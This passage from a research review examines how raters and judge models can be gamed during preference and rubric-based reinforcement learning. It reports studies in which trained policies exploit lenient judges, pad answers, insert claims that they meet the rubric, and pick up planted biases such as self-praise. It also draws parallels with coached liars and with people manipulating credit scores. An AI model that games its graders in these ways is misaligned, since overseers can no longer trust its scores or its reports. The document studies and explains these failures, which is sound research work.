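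Longer answers also tend to win votes. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on models that search the web and found a length coefficient of 0.334. At that value, an answer one unit longer on the study's standardised scale would win about 58% of votes if nothing else differed. The coefficient was about half as large for simple factual questions. *SciArena* (2025), where researchers vote on answers to scientific questions, reports a length coefficient of 0.141.

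Other collections show even less preference for length. In the votes that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Preferring longer answers is not always a mistake, since some questions need them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which balancing the training data for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

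Citations are the closest thing in these studies to the invented statistics that fooled raters. On Search Arena, answers with more citations won more votes. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in a sample of about 800 conversations. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so irrelevant citations seem to have helped almost as much as supporting ones.

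Experts are more careful, though not always. The researchers who voted in SciArena preferred citations that supported the text, and cared much less about how many there were. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed those votes, and found that researchers slightly preferred fewer citations, from a wider range of sources, once the number of citations was separated from their variety and from the length of the answer. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, raters with PhD-level training also marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. But *OmniScientist* (2025) found that literature reviews with more citations consistently scored higher, even against reviews that used fewer sources more thoughtfully.

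Formatting can influence a vote only if the two answers are formatted differently. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), one answer had more structured formatting than the other in 71% of Arena pairs, but in only 20% of pairs in PRISM, a collection about values. The same preference for lists and headings would therefore affect far more votes on Arena than in PRISM.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI partner hedged on exactly the statements that were wrong. Acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones hardly changed. So people respond sensibly to doubt when a model expresses it at the right moments, but a policy rewarded for acceptance could regain those 25 points by never hedging. When the AI instead hedged according to its own uncertainty, it hedged on 13 correct statements as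 well as 29 wrong ones, and the effect on acceptance was no longer statistically significant.

Apart from the hedging experiment, these are correlations, and people may be responding to something else that goes with length or citations. A judge model can still rely on such features, as Hou and colleagues point out, and so can a reward model. Modest averages can also lead to large effects. The coefficient for citations on Search Arena was 0.209. In the example above, a reward of about that size for an invented statistic was enough to raise the frequency of invented statistics from 10% to 45%. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a real case in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length. It also warns that a developer who corrects for length alone may push the policy towards flattery and confidence instead.

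Reward models add distortions of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared them with people on deliberately altered answers, and found that they overrated vague and jargon-filled answers much more than structured ones. Raters have some defence against a policy that exploits these distortions, because they don't share them and can reject the results. They have much less defence when the policy exploits a weakness that the reward model learned from them.

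The French government's public arena, *compar:IA* (2026), treats such biases as ordinary features of human judgement that are hard to remove when people vote. It publishes the votes so that researchers can look for the biases and correct them afterwards.

### Do errors gather where raters miss them?

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute turn this concern into a general argument. They consider a future in which AI agents do much of the research on making AI safe. Some of that work has no clear standard of success, and people make systematic mistakes when judging it. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors will mostly be ones they miss, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone.

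They offer no experiment, and they concede that many errors by current models are still fairly easy to catch. But the older experiments fit their argument. In the study of online profiles, selecting for raters' approval raised the rate at which they mistook AI profiles for human ones from 51.6% to 65.7%. Wen and colleagues found the same shift on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. When they trained on true correctness instead, the remaining errors fooled people far less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the shift, rather than training itself.

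The kinds of errors a policy learns to make should depend on who rates its outputs. Training on Search Arena votes does little to discourage irrelevant citations, whereas training on votes from SciArena's researchers should discourage them somewhat. Changing the raters may therefore only change which errors go unpenalised.

The argument also doesn't show whether more errors get past the raters in total. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues, while raters' acceptance of its wrong answers rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original one. No study has found both changes together, but they could occur together. Raters would then accept slightly fewer wrong answers, 20% of all answers instead of about 24%, and catch far fewer, 8% instead of 27%. A developer who counted only the errors that raters caught would think the model's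 errors had fallen by more than two-thirds, when they had fallen by less than half.

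## How rubrics become training rewards, and how models exploit them

With a rubric, developers state what a good answer should contain and reward the policy for supplying it. This should leave less room for flattery and padding than holistic judgement, where the policy has to discover what raters like. Rubrics do seem to train better models than overall scores do, but policies exploit rubrics too, and can do so even when the judge applies every criterion correctly.

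### From criteria to reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into rewards in five steps:

1. A strong language model reads a question and a reference answer, and writes a list of criteria for that question, each with a weight.
2. The policy writes 16 answers to the question without seeing the criteria.
3. A judge model decides whether each answer meets each criterion, yes or no.
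4. A formula combines the verdicts on each answer into a score between 0 and 1.
5. The developers adjust the policy to make the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

The last step uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each answer's score with the average score for the same question. A criterion that all 16 answers meet, or that none of them meets, therefore has no effect on the update. Developers typically keep the penalty for drifting from the original model, as Shan and Shao (2026) explain in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

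Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the formula for the score as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion k holds and 0 otherwise. Faults have negative weights, and an answer earns those points by avoiding the fault.

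One of the rubrics Gunjal and colleagues published is for a question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene. The table applies a shortened version to an invented answer. The answer correctly chooses ethanol, explains that ethanol is polar and benzene isn't, and mentions that boric acid forms hydrogen bonds with ethanol. It then wrongly treats boric acid as a salt whose solubility product (Ksp) determines which solvent dissolves it better.

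| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says boric acid is more soluble in ethanol | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Explains this by polarity | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Discusses Ksp and notes that boric acid is covalent, not ionic | 4 | no | 0 |
| Explains how "immulcifiers" could change solubility | 4 | no | 0 |
| Uses the chemical properties of the acid and the solvents | 4 | yes | 4 |
| Gives further examples or detail | 2 | no | 0 |
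| Fault: treats boric acid as an ionic compound | −1 | yes | 0 |

The answer gets 14 of 25 points, a score of 0.56. The criterion for its chemical error lowered the score by only 0.04, whereas a paragraph about immulcifiers would have added 0.16. "Immulcifier" looks like a mistake for "emulsifier" in the original question. The model that wrote the rubric copied the word and made discussing it worth almost as much as giving the right answer.

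### What rubrics gained over overall scores

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with the usual alternative, in which a judge model rates each answer from 1 to 10. Training with rubrics improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In a further experiment, they trained on HealthBench's own questions and varied the information they gave the judge for rating.

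| What the judge saw besides the question and the answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone produced about two-thirds of the full gain, so some of the benefit comes from telling the judge what the right answer is. HealthBench also favours this kind of training because it grades answers by rubric. In addition, GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards and did the final grading. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing, since a multiple-choice test leaves little room for pleasing a grader.

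The best results came from combining a rubric with holistic judgement, where the judge read the criteria and then gave one overall rating. This did better than adding up the weighted verdicts. In hiring studies, by contrast, formulas usually beat experts' overall impressions. But the weights here were rough, and a judge giving an overall rating can perhaps discount a bad criterion, such as the one about immulcifiers.

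Removing the importance labels didn't hurt (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them), which fits Dawes's argument that exact weights matter little. Removing the criteria about faults made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect these criteria were too vague to be useful, because writing them requires anticipating the mistakes a policy will make.

Rubrics helped most when the judge was weakest. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge, the trained policy scored 22.0% without rubrics and 26.7% with them. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy scored 25.3% without rubrics and 27.9% with them.

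In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried something similar on 130,000 instructions from real conversations. They had models of different sizes attempt each instruction, and had a larger model turn the ways an answer could fail into a checklist. A judge model scored answers from 0 to 100 on each item, and short programs checked anything that code could settle, such as whether a text contained a certain word. They then trained the policy on pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher weighted average score.

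| Source of the training signal | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 |
| Judge model, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 |
| Skywork, a leading reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 |

FollowBench and InFoBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and Arena-Hard tests general helpfulness. Checklists were the only method that improved the model on all five of the study's benchmarks, though Skywork did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval. Training with the same judge but no checklist made the model slightly worse. In one example, the judge gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave the translation 95 and the jumble 0.

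Yet Skywork was better than the checklists at picking the answer people preferred, particularly on safety questions (93.0% against 71.4%). So a developer can't choose a training signal just by measuring how often it matches people's preferences.

Viswanathan and colleagues also saw an early sign of gaming. Some models began to write an overview of the response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist to discourage this.

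### When the judge credits what isn't there

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did the most thorough study of how rubric training goes wrong. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy four times, twice on medical questions and twice on scientific ones. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini was the judge for one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B for the other. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers by the same rubrics. The policy never received rewards from the panel, so any gain that appeared only in the training judge's scores was suspect.

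On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. Its mistakes were mostly lenient. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%. A policy can gain more from lenient mistakes than from harsh ones, because it can learn to write answers that trigger them.

To see whether the policy was learning this, the researchers defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check:

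$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and all three panel members reject criteria worth 13 of those points, the rate is 65%. (Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, use a simpler measure, the share of all criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects.)

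| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These rates don't measure gaming alone. A judge that makes random mistakes will wrongly credit some new criteria at every check, even if the policy has learned nothing. The rate could also rise because the policy has run out of real improvements while the judge's mistakes continue as before.

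Other results make gaming a more likely explanation. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the training judge's score kept rising. Performance on HealthBench, which yet another model graded, peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, HealthBench scores kept nearly all of their gain to the end. So training with the weak judge improved the policy for the first half of the run, but after that the policy mostly learned to exploit the judge. The pattern was similar for policies two and four times larger.

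The researchers collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs and sorted them by type of mistake. The examples below are invented and use the boric acid rubric.

| The judge's mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credits part of a criterion as if it were the whole | 36.0% | The answer discusses Ksp but never notes that boric acid is covalent |
| Treats something as stated when it isn't | 34.6% | The answer calls ethanol polar, and the judge assumes it has explained why that matters |
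| Accepts something that is merely related | 29.4% | The answer mentions soap, and the judge credits an explanation of emulsifiers |

The mistake about Ksp would raise the answer's score from 0.56 to 0.72. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind of mistake were nearly the same and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that these are general weaknesses of checking answers against rubrics. That is plausible, although AI models also described and sorted the mistakes, and the way they did this may have made the proportions look more alike than they were.

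These findings depend on the panel being right. In a separate test with answers from older models, the researchers compared the panel's verdicts with those of medical and scientific experts. On a measure that weights "met" and "not met" equally, where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79 and 81. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both medicine and science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 and 75 respectively. When the panel rejects something that GPT-OSS-120B credited, the panel may therefore be wrong, and the true exploitation rate under GPT-OSS-120B could be well below 15%. Panel error is less likely to explain the rise under GPT-4o-mini.

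Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers given the rubric, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the policy learns what the rubric rewards. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's scores stopped rising. The measure's correlation with the panel's scores was at least 0.91 in every run, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

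A policy can also claim in its answer that the answer meets the rubric. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate answers that a larger model had written while seeing the rubric, then trained it on science questions with rubric rewards. After 600 steps, 75.2% of its answers contained phrases about the rubric or about their own correctness, structure or length. One answer was supposed to derive a formula in statistical physics. It included a claim to be at least 7,000 words long and the words "The response meets the rubric criteria", and it got a perfect score.

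The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with an instruction not to credit such claims. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, which suggests the judge could recognise empty claims when told to. Another model had instead prepared for rubric training by learning from word-by-word feedback on its own drafts. Its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, so this kind of gaming isn't inevitable.

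### When the rubric leaves things out

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and compared its answers to 500 questions with those of the original model. When the panel of three models judged by the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original on 78.4%. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 questions, and on 304 of those the panel chose the trained model with the rubrics and the original without them.

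Without the rubrics, the panel rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were more complete but worse in every other respect. Their average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

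The researchers attribute this to what the rubrics rewarded. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, had 90.2% of the weight, and absence-based criteria, which it meets by avoiding a fault, had 8.6%. The imbalance arises because people can list the facts a good answer should mention but can't list every way an answer might be false, bloated or irrelevant.

Such a rubric encourages a policy to keep writing. Suppose one more sentence has a probability p of meeting a criterion worth w points, and a probability q of committing a fault worth v points. The sentence raises the expected score whenever

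$$p\,w > q\,v$$

A sentence with a 10% chance of earning 4 points and a 30% chance of committing a 1-point fault adds 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points on average, although it is three times as likely to do harm as good. If the rubric doesn't mention the fault, it loses no points, so adding any sentence that might earn a point raises the expected score.

The policy's behaviour was consistent with this. During training, the share of presence-based criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based ones fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which a model can add to almost any answer. The share rose much less, from 21.1% to 33.7%, for criteria that required a specific fact, presumably because the policy has to know the fact to meet them.

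When the policy's answer to a given question met more presence-based criteria, it usually contained more claims and more false ones. The proportion of false claims hardly changed, so each claim doesn't seem to have become more likely to be false. But the number of false claims probably matters more than the proportion to a patient who reads the whole answer, so a developer who tracked only the proportion could miss the problem.

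The judges without a rubric still had some rules. Mahmoud and colleagues gave them the qualities named in the table, asked them to count false claims, and told them to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Two of the qualities, conciseness and relevance, directly penalise padding. These instructions were in effect a short general rubric that was strict where the training rubrics were lax. People who wanted thorough answers might have preferred the trained model more often, but a difference in taste wouldn't explain the fall in factual correctness.

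A better judge reduced the damage, even to qualities the rubric left out. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

On HealthBench's questions, the same trained policy lost only 0.24 points of overall quality. HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to absence-based criteria (22.5%), and Mahmoud and colleagues think this fits their explanation. But the policy had still trained on the lopsided rubrics, so the comparison can't show what training on more balanced ones would do.

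The researchers acknowledge that they did not retrain with rubrics rewritten to give faults more weight, so they have shown only a correlation between lopsided rubrics and worse answers. They also note that their reference judges are AI models and may share blind spots with the judges they assess. They ran each training set-up only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance.

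### Planting a bias to see whether the policy finds it

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases, so it is hard to say which ones a policy has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting the biases themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, has one judge score an answer by the rubric and another look for a single irrelevant feature:

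$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5 \times \text{bonus}$$

The bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. An answer that deserves 0.5 and has the feature therefore gets the same reward as a perfect answer without it. The researchers recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the reward began to rise but the rubric score did not.

They tried four features on each of two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. The features were favoured words (such as "empower" or "feel free"), a friendly closing, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid three-part structure. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, learned to exploit six of the eight combinations.

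| Task | Feature | Odds ratio early in training | Exploitation begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Friendly closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Favoured words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Three-part structure | not reported | never |
| Instructions | Favoured words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Three-part structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
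| Instructions | Friendly closing | not reported | never |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in good answers and in poor ones during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and 0.53 means the odds of finding it in a good answer were about half those in a poor one. Within each task, the policy exploited features with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature when it often appears in good answers, while the low scores of poor answers delay this for a feature that appears mostly in them.

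The researchers think the policy never found the other two because it wrote such answers too rarely. Training can only reinforce what the policy sometimes writes, and a model rarely ends an instruction-following task with a friendly goodbye.

A larger bonus led to earlier exploitation. When the bonus for favoured words in health answers was worth 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, exploitation began at steps 133, 91 and 70 respectively.

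How far a policy then took a feature seems to have depended on how easily it could produce it. For most features, the share of answers containing them rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The three-part structure spread much more slowly, and changing the size of the bonus barely affected its speed. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the favoured words every time, the friendly closing 99% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the structure only 66% of the time. The explanation is sensible, but it rests on a single slow case.

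Self-praise took longest to appear and lowered scores the most. On a test of following instructions, the original model scored 31.7, and a model trained the same way but without a planted bias scored 33.3. The model that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7, compared with 27.3 for those that had learned the favoured words or the three-part structure. The order was the same on HealthBench, where the self-praising model fell from 42.8 to 36.1. The other two health models still scored slightly above the original, so a model can improve a little while gaming its judge.

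These results come from one small policy, and a fixed bonus of 0.5 may be larger and more consistent than most natural biases. An AI model also assigned the rubric scores, although in a small check they differed from the researchers' own scores by only 0.095 on average.

### What carries over to human raters

People could hardly replace the judge model in this kind of training. The medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues used about 12,500 questions, with 16 answers to each and five passes through the data, or about a million answers. Each question had 26 criteria on average, so the judge model gave about 26 million verdicts. At three minutes per answer, human raters would need 50,000 hours. People are more likely to write the rubrics, grade a sample to check the judge model, or supply ratings to train a reward model.

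The problem of incomplete rubrics should carry over almost entirely to human raters, because it doesn't depend on who applies the criteria. A rater who follows the boric acid rubric faithfully must give four points for a paragraph about immulcifiers, and can't deduct any for a false claim the rubric doesn't mention. She may well notice the claim, as the panel did when it judged without the rubric. But if her only task is to mark criteria as met or not met, the developers won't hear about it.

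It is less clear how far the judges' mistakes carry over to human raters. A tired person could easily give credit when an answer meets only half of a two-part criterion, or mistake a mention for an explanation, and even physicians often disagreed about HealthBench's criteria. But most people would probably not be fooled by a statement in the answer that it meets the rubric. None of these studies measured how often human raters make such mistakes, or whether a policy can learn to cause them.

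Human raters also can't easily notice when a policy has begun to game them. In the CHERRL study, five authors who had learned which feature to look for read 120 answers without knowing which stage of training each came from. Any two of them agreed on how prominent the feature was 85% of the time. Ordinary raters don't know what to look for, and they see one answer at a time, so a friendly closing or a sentence of reassurance looks harmless. AI monitors that read sampled answers from each stage separately missed the gaming in three of the six runs, whereas an AI agent that compared early answers with late ones detected it in all six.

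The order in which the policy found the planted features may be the most useful result for people who write rater instructions. If the same order holds for people's biases, a policy will first exploit features that often accompany good answers, such as citations, specific figures and clear headings, which are also the features a sensible person would choose as cues.

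## What people do when told how they will be judged

In rubric training, a policy usually has to discover by trial and error what earns a reward, whereas a person who is told the criteria can act on them at once. Her score will probably rise, but this isn't necessarily gaming, because her work may have improved. Even if it hasn't, the ranking stays the same if everyone's score rises by the same amount, as in the worked model. Disclosing the criteria does the most harm when people who deserve low scores gain more from it than people who deserve high ones.

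To detect that, an experiment needs both kinds of people, and some of each kind must know the criteria while others don't. Not all the experiments below do this. They come from lie detection and from a phone app in Kenya, and trained coders or a formula did the scoring. They therefore show how people respond to being told the criteria, but not how well raters of AI outputs would judge those responses.

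### Teaching liars what truth sounds like

Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) is a list of 19 features that psychologists use to assess the credibility of statements, originally those of children in sexual abuse cases. Most of the features, such as reported speech or an unusual detail, count as signs of truth because they are hard to invent. Others, such as admitting to having forgotten something, count because liars avoid them for fear of making a bad impression. A liar who has read the list no longer has that reason to avoid them.

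In *Will the truth come out?* (2002), Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues interviewed children and students about who had wiped a blackboard. Before the interview, they taught some of the participants some of the criteria. Truth-tellers scored higher than liars only when the liars didn't know the criteria.

Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues, in *Let Me Inform You How to Tell a Convincing Story*, reused the same set-up with 180 people, the youngest aged six. The truth-tellers played a game of Connect 4 with an experimenter while somebody came in and wiped the board. The liars played no game. The experimenter told them she had wiped the board herself and asked them to pretend that someone else had done it during a game. Everyone could gain money or a present by convincing an interviewer.

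Half of the participants heard only that plenty of detail would make them more convincing. The other half got the same advice and, except for the youngest children, seven more tips. These included repeating what people had said, mentioning something unexpected (such as dropping a disc on the floor), correcting themselves, and saying they had forgotten a small detail. This second group also practised their stories with the experimenter, who prompted them for anything they had left out. The advice and practice together took less than ten minutes.

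Coders then scored the interviews on 15 of the CBCA criteria and on a shorter scheme called Reality Monitoring, which nobody had explained to the participants. An account scores higher on Reality Monitoring if it includes sights, sounds, places and times, and if it leaves out reasoning such as "she must have been clever".

| Scoring scheme | What participants knew | Truth-tellers | Liars | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
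| CBCA (0 to 15) | Give detail | 6.50 | 5.80 | 0.70 |
| CBCA (0 to 15) | Full coaching | about 7.0 | about 6.6 | about 0.4 |
| Reality Monitoring (0 to 5) | Give detail | 3.95 | 2.65 | 1.30 |
| Reality Monitoring (0 to 5) | Full coaching | 3.60 | 2.95 | 0.65 |

The approximate figures follow from the overall averages if half of the truth-tellers and half of the liars received the full coaching.

On CBCA, both groups gained from coaching, but the liars seem to have gained more. The gap between the two groups was statistically significant among people who had only the advice about detail and not among those with the full coaching. But a direct test of whether the gap had shrunk found no significant difference, so this comparison is weak evidence that liars gained more. On Reality Monitoring, the gap halved and the same test was significant. Together with the 2002 result, this makes it fairly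 likely that coaching helps liars more, though how much more is uncertain.

The truth-tellers hadn't heard of Reality Monitoring, and their scores on it fell. This may be because the tips encouraged people to describe how others had felt, and a remark like "I think she was a bit annoyed" may count as reasoning, which lowers the score.

CBCA, as used here, was easy to satisfy because a statement earned the point for most criteria if the feature appeared once. A liar could therefore earn points by inventing a single quotation or mentioning a dropped disc. The medical policy that learned to add safety disclaimers exploited a similar weakness in its scoring.

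Coaching had no effect on the six- to eight-year-olds, but they learned only three of the criteria, and Vrij and colleagues suspect that longer training might have worked. CBCA scores were also higher for people with better social skills, mainly when they were lying. In the worked model, differences like this in how easily people can fake a cue reduce the cue's value.

The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of disclosing a single cue, because everybody knew that detail was convincing and there was no uninformed group for comparison. Still, among people who knew only about detail, both scoring schemes could distinguish liars from truth-tellers.

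### Telling people that someone may check

The verifiability approach is based on the liar's dilemma, the risk that an investigator will disprove an added detail. Coders count only details that an identifiable witness, a camera or a record could confirm.

In *The verifiability approach*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) collected written statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who hadn't. They told half of the participants beforehand that the investigator would look at whether the details could be verified. Truth-tellers who were told this added checkable details but liars didn't, so telling people made the lies easier to detect.

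This differs from the coaching experiments in who stood to gain. An honest person may not think to mention that she bought a sandwich at a particular counter at noon, but she can easily add it once she knows that it matters. A liar who claims to have bought the sandwich has to worry that someone will ask at the counter.

In *The verifiability approach to deception detection* (2021), Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues repeated the informed half of the experiment with 72 people in Amsterdam. The repeat was worth doing because each of the 13 earlier reports on the method had at least one of its three inventors as an author. The liars stole and copied a statistics exam, while the truth-tellers did ordinary activities on campus.

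| Informed participants only | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable details, truth-tellers | 17.9 | 7.2 |
| Checkable details, liars | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Cohen's d, checkable details | 1.14 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's d, all details | 1.56 | 0.80 |

The replication found the main effect again, but at less than half its original size. At a d of 0.50, a randomly chosen truth-teller gives more checkable details than a randomly chosen liar about 64% of the time. Some of the drop may be because truth-tellers had only 15 minutes to account for, compared with 30 in the original, and so had less to report. The replication had no uninformed group, so it can't confirm that telling people about the check helps.

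The last row of the table shows a problem for the method. In both experiments, counting all the details separated liars from truth-tellers better than counting only the checkable ones. In the replication, liars gave fewer uncheckable details than truth-tellers, 13.8 on average compared with 17.6. The replication team had predicted the opposite, since the theory suggests that liars fill their stories with details nobody can check. The liars seem to have given fewer details of both kinds. An interviewer might therefore do best to announce that checkable details matter and then count every detail. Nobody in these studies tested that approach, though, and liars who found out about it could presumably pad their statements with uncheckable details.

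Despite the warning, the interviewers never checked anything, and only 46% of the participants in the replication thought it likely that they would. Among those who did, the d for checkable details was 0.64, slightly higher than for the whole group, but with only 33 people the difference means little. If a threat of checking works mainly because people believe it, its effect will probably fade among people who face the same interviewer every week and never see anyone caught.

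Two reviews of the wider literature put the average gap close to the replication's. *The Verifiability Approach* (Palena, Caso and colleagues, 2021), which two of the method's inventors co-wrote, found an average difference of 0.42 standard deviations across 20 comparisons, and its size depended on whether the interviewees knew about the check. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) found a difference of 0.49 across 28 comparisons. In that review, the gap was substantially larger for suspects' alibis, but smaller when people had an incentive to appear credible. Incentives in these experiments were small (in the replication, a convincing statement earned a place in a draw for €35), so such a criterion may work less well where a good rating is worth a lot.

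In the replication, the liars also learned about the check after they had committed the theft, so they could change only their account of it. A thief who knew the rule that morning could prepare for the check, for example by buying a coffee on the way to the exam and keeping the receipt.

### Paying people in Kenya to look rich

Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through phone apps that score applicants on how they use their phones. At the time of the study, 27% of adults had such a loan outstanding. Borrowers have learned in time to change their behavior which habits raise their credit limits.

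Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built an app that imitated the lenders' and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so the app paid people for appearing to be a certain type of person. The study had four stages:

1. The researchers surveyed people about their income and other characteristics, recorded how they normally used their phones, and fitted a standard rule that predicted the first from the second.
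2. They paid people to change one habit at a time, chosen at random, to see how easily each could be changed.
3. They used the results to fit a second, robust rule, which gives less weight to habits that are easy to change.
4. They offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (roughly $10) to anyone the app classified as, for example, a high earner. Chance decided which rule applied and whether people could see it.

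In the second stage, some habits were much easier to change than others. For each cent offered per action, people sent about 24 more texts a week but called only 0.5 more people during working hours. Incoming messages and calls were harder to increase than outgoing ones because they depend on other people. Statistics such as the variation in call length were harder to change than simple averages.

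High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts than others, so the standard rule added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The robust rule cut the reward for calls a little, to 0.542 cents, and the penalty for texts much more, to 0.107 cents. It also dropped the standard rule's small reward for incoming texts and added a small penalty for texts in the evening.

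When people knew only the goal, they seem to have guessed wrong about how high earners use their phones. On average they made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. People who could see the rule, and try out changes on a calculator in the app, made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. All these averages could be due to chance, but they suggest that telling people what quality a rater is looking for is a much weaker form of disclosure than listing the cues.

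The table shows the typical difference, in dollars, between each rule's payments and what the person's true characteristics called for. Large differences count more heavily.

| What the rule had to predict | Rule | Secret | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Standard | 3.24 | 3.87 |
| Income | Robust | 3.23 | 3.66 |
| Income, intelligence and phone activity, pooled | Standard | 4.00 | 4.93 |
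| Income, intelligence and phone activity, pooled | Robust | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Across all three characteristics, revealing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, and revealing the robust rule raised its error by 13%. Björkegren and colleagues report an increase of only 8% from disclosure because they compare the revealed robust rule with the secret standard one. That comparison suits a lender who uses a secret rule today and may soon have to publish it. The 23% and 13% figures measure how much disclosure worsens a given rule.

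The income figures are somewhat uncertain. Each is based on 74 to 91 weekly results, and the error was about 30 cents lower under a secret rule than in ordinary weeks, though people had no reason to behave differently. Chance differences between groups may therefore be about half as large as the apparent effect of revealing the standard rule.

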